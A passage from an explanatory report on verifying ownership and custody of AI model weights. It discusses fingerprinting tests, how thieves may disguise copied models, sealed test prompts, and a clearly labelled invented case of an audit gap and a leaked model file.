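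A few hundred tokens of a model's text can be enough to identify it, but this method requires the developer to repeat the end of the training run several times with the data reshuffled. If the run cost $100 million, repeating the last 1% would cost about $1 million each time.

### Deliberate disguise

Most of these results come from ordinary alterations, but a thief who expects a test can try to defeat it. *FNF* (2026) describes "weight repackaging", in which somebody adds layers to a copied model or widens it, then trains it further and presents it as original. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that deliberate attacks defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while the models stayed useful. Ritch did not test Spanner against an attacker.

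Keeping the test prompts secret makes a test harder to evade. Tang and colleagues let an attacker who knew exactly how TrFP worked retrain a model to evade it. The attacker succeeded completely on prompts it chose itself, but on the owner's 200 secret prompts the similarity stayed above the threshold. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), an attacker who had obtained half of the test prompts could make those useless, but the others mostly still worked.

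The auditor could therefore seal several sets of test prompts at the ceremony, put a salted hash of each in the record, and open only one set per dispute. TrFP's fingerprint of a trillion-parameter model is about 0.14 MB, so it is easy to store. However, researchers have tried these tests mostly on models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody knows how well they work against a capable thief with a frontier model. A clear match is strong evidence that the file descends from the developer's model, but the absence of a match is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

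### A broken record: an invented case

Suppose a developer called Larkfield finishes a model in January. An auditor draws up a custody record that lists a published hash, six encrypted copies at two sites, and a wrapping key that takes three of seven custodians to use. In April Larkfield sends two more copies to a new cloud host. In June it fine-tunes the model and adds an entry for the new version to the record. In July the auditor reviews the two original sites and the June entry, but her contract doesn't cover the cloud host or the April transfer. In September Larkfield announces that it has sole custody of its model.

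Anyone with access can still verify the claim about the finished weights by matching the January files to the January hash. Customers now use the June version, which has a different hash and its own entry.

For the six original copies, the evidence supports the claim about the listed places until July. From then until the next review, the claim depends on Larkfield's own logs. No independent party has checked anything about the two copies at the host.

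The claim that no single employee can take the weights may still be literally true, but it could mislead outsiders. The host's administrators don't work for Larkfield, and one of them might be able to read the weights in a server's memory.

Larkfield couldn't have proved sole custody even in January, and the April gap makes the claim less credible. Larkfield could accurately say that it knows of no other copy and that no auditor has examined the April transfer. Anyone who copied the weights during the transfer got the January version, since the June version didn't exist yet. But the June version may be exposed to the same weakness if Larkfield runs it at the same host.

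The auditor can partly fill the gap if both companies kept their logs. Two 2 TB copies should have produced about 4 TB of traffic. If 6 TB left Larkfield's network, the extra 2 TB would need an explanation. But the traffic records wouldn't reveal a copy made inside the host's data centre. Brundage and colleagues recommend that major changes trigger a review, and a new host would be a sensible trigger. A review in April could have examined the host's systems before the weights arrived.

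In October a file appears online, and its hash matches nothing in the record. The test of this file relies on the January weights and the sealed prompts, so the April gap doesn't affect it. Several methods find a clear match. On Ritch's scale, the file is 0.02 from the January model and 0.14 from the June version, so it is probably a compressed copy of the January model.

If Larkfield did not make and release that copy itself, its claim of sole custody is false. Theft during the April transfer is an obvious possible explanation, but a thief could also have taken the weights during training or from one of the original sites after the July review.
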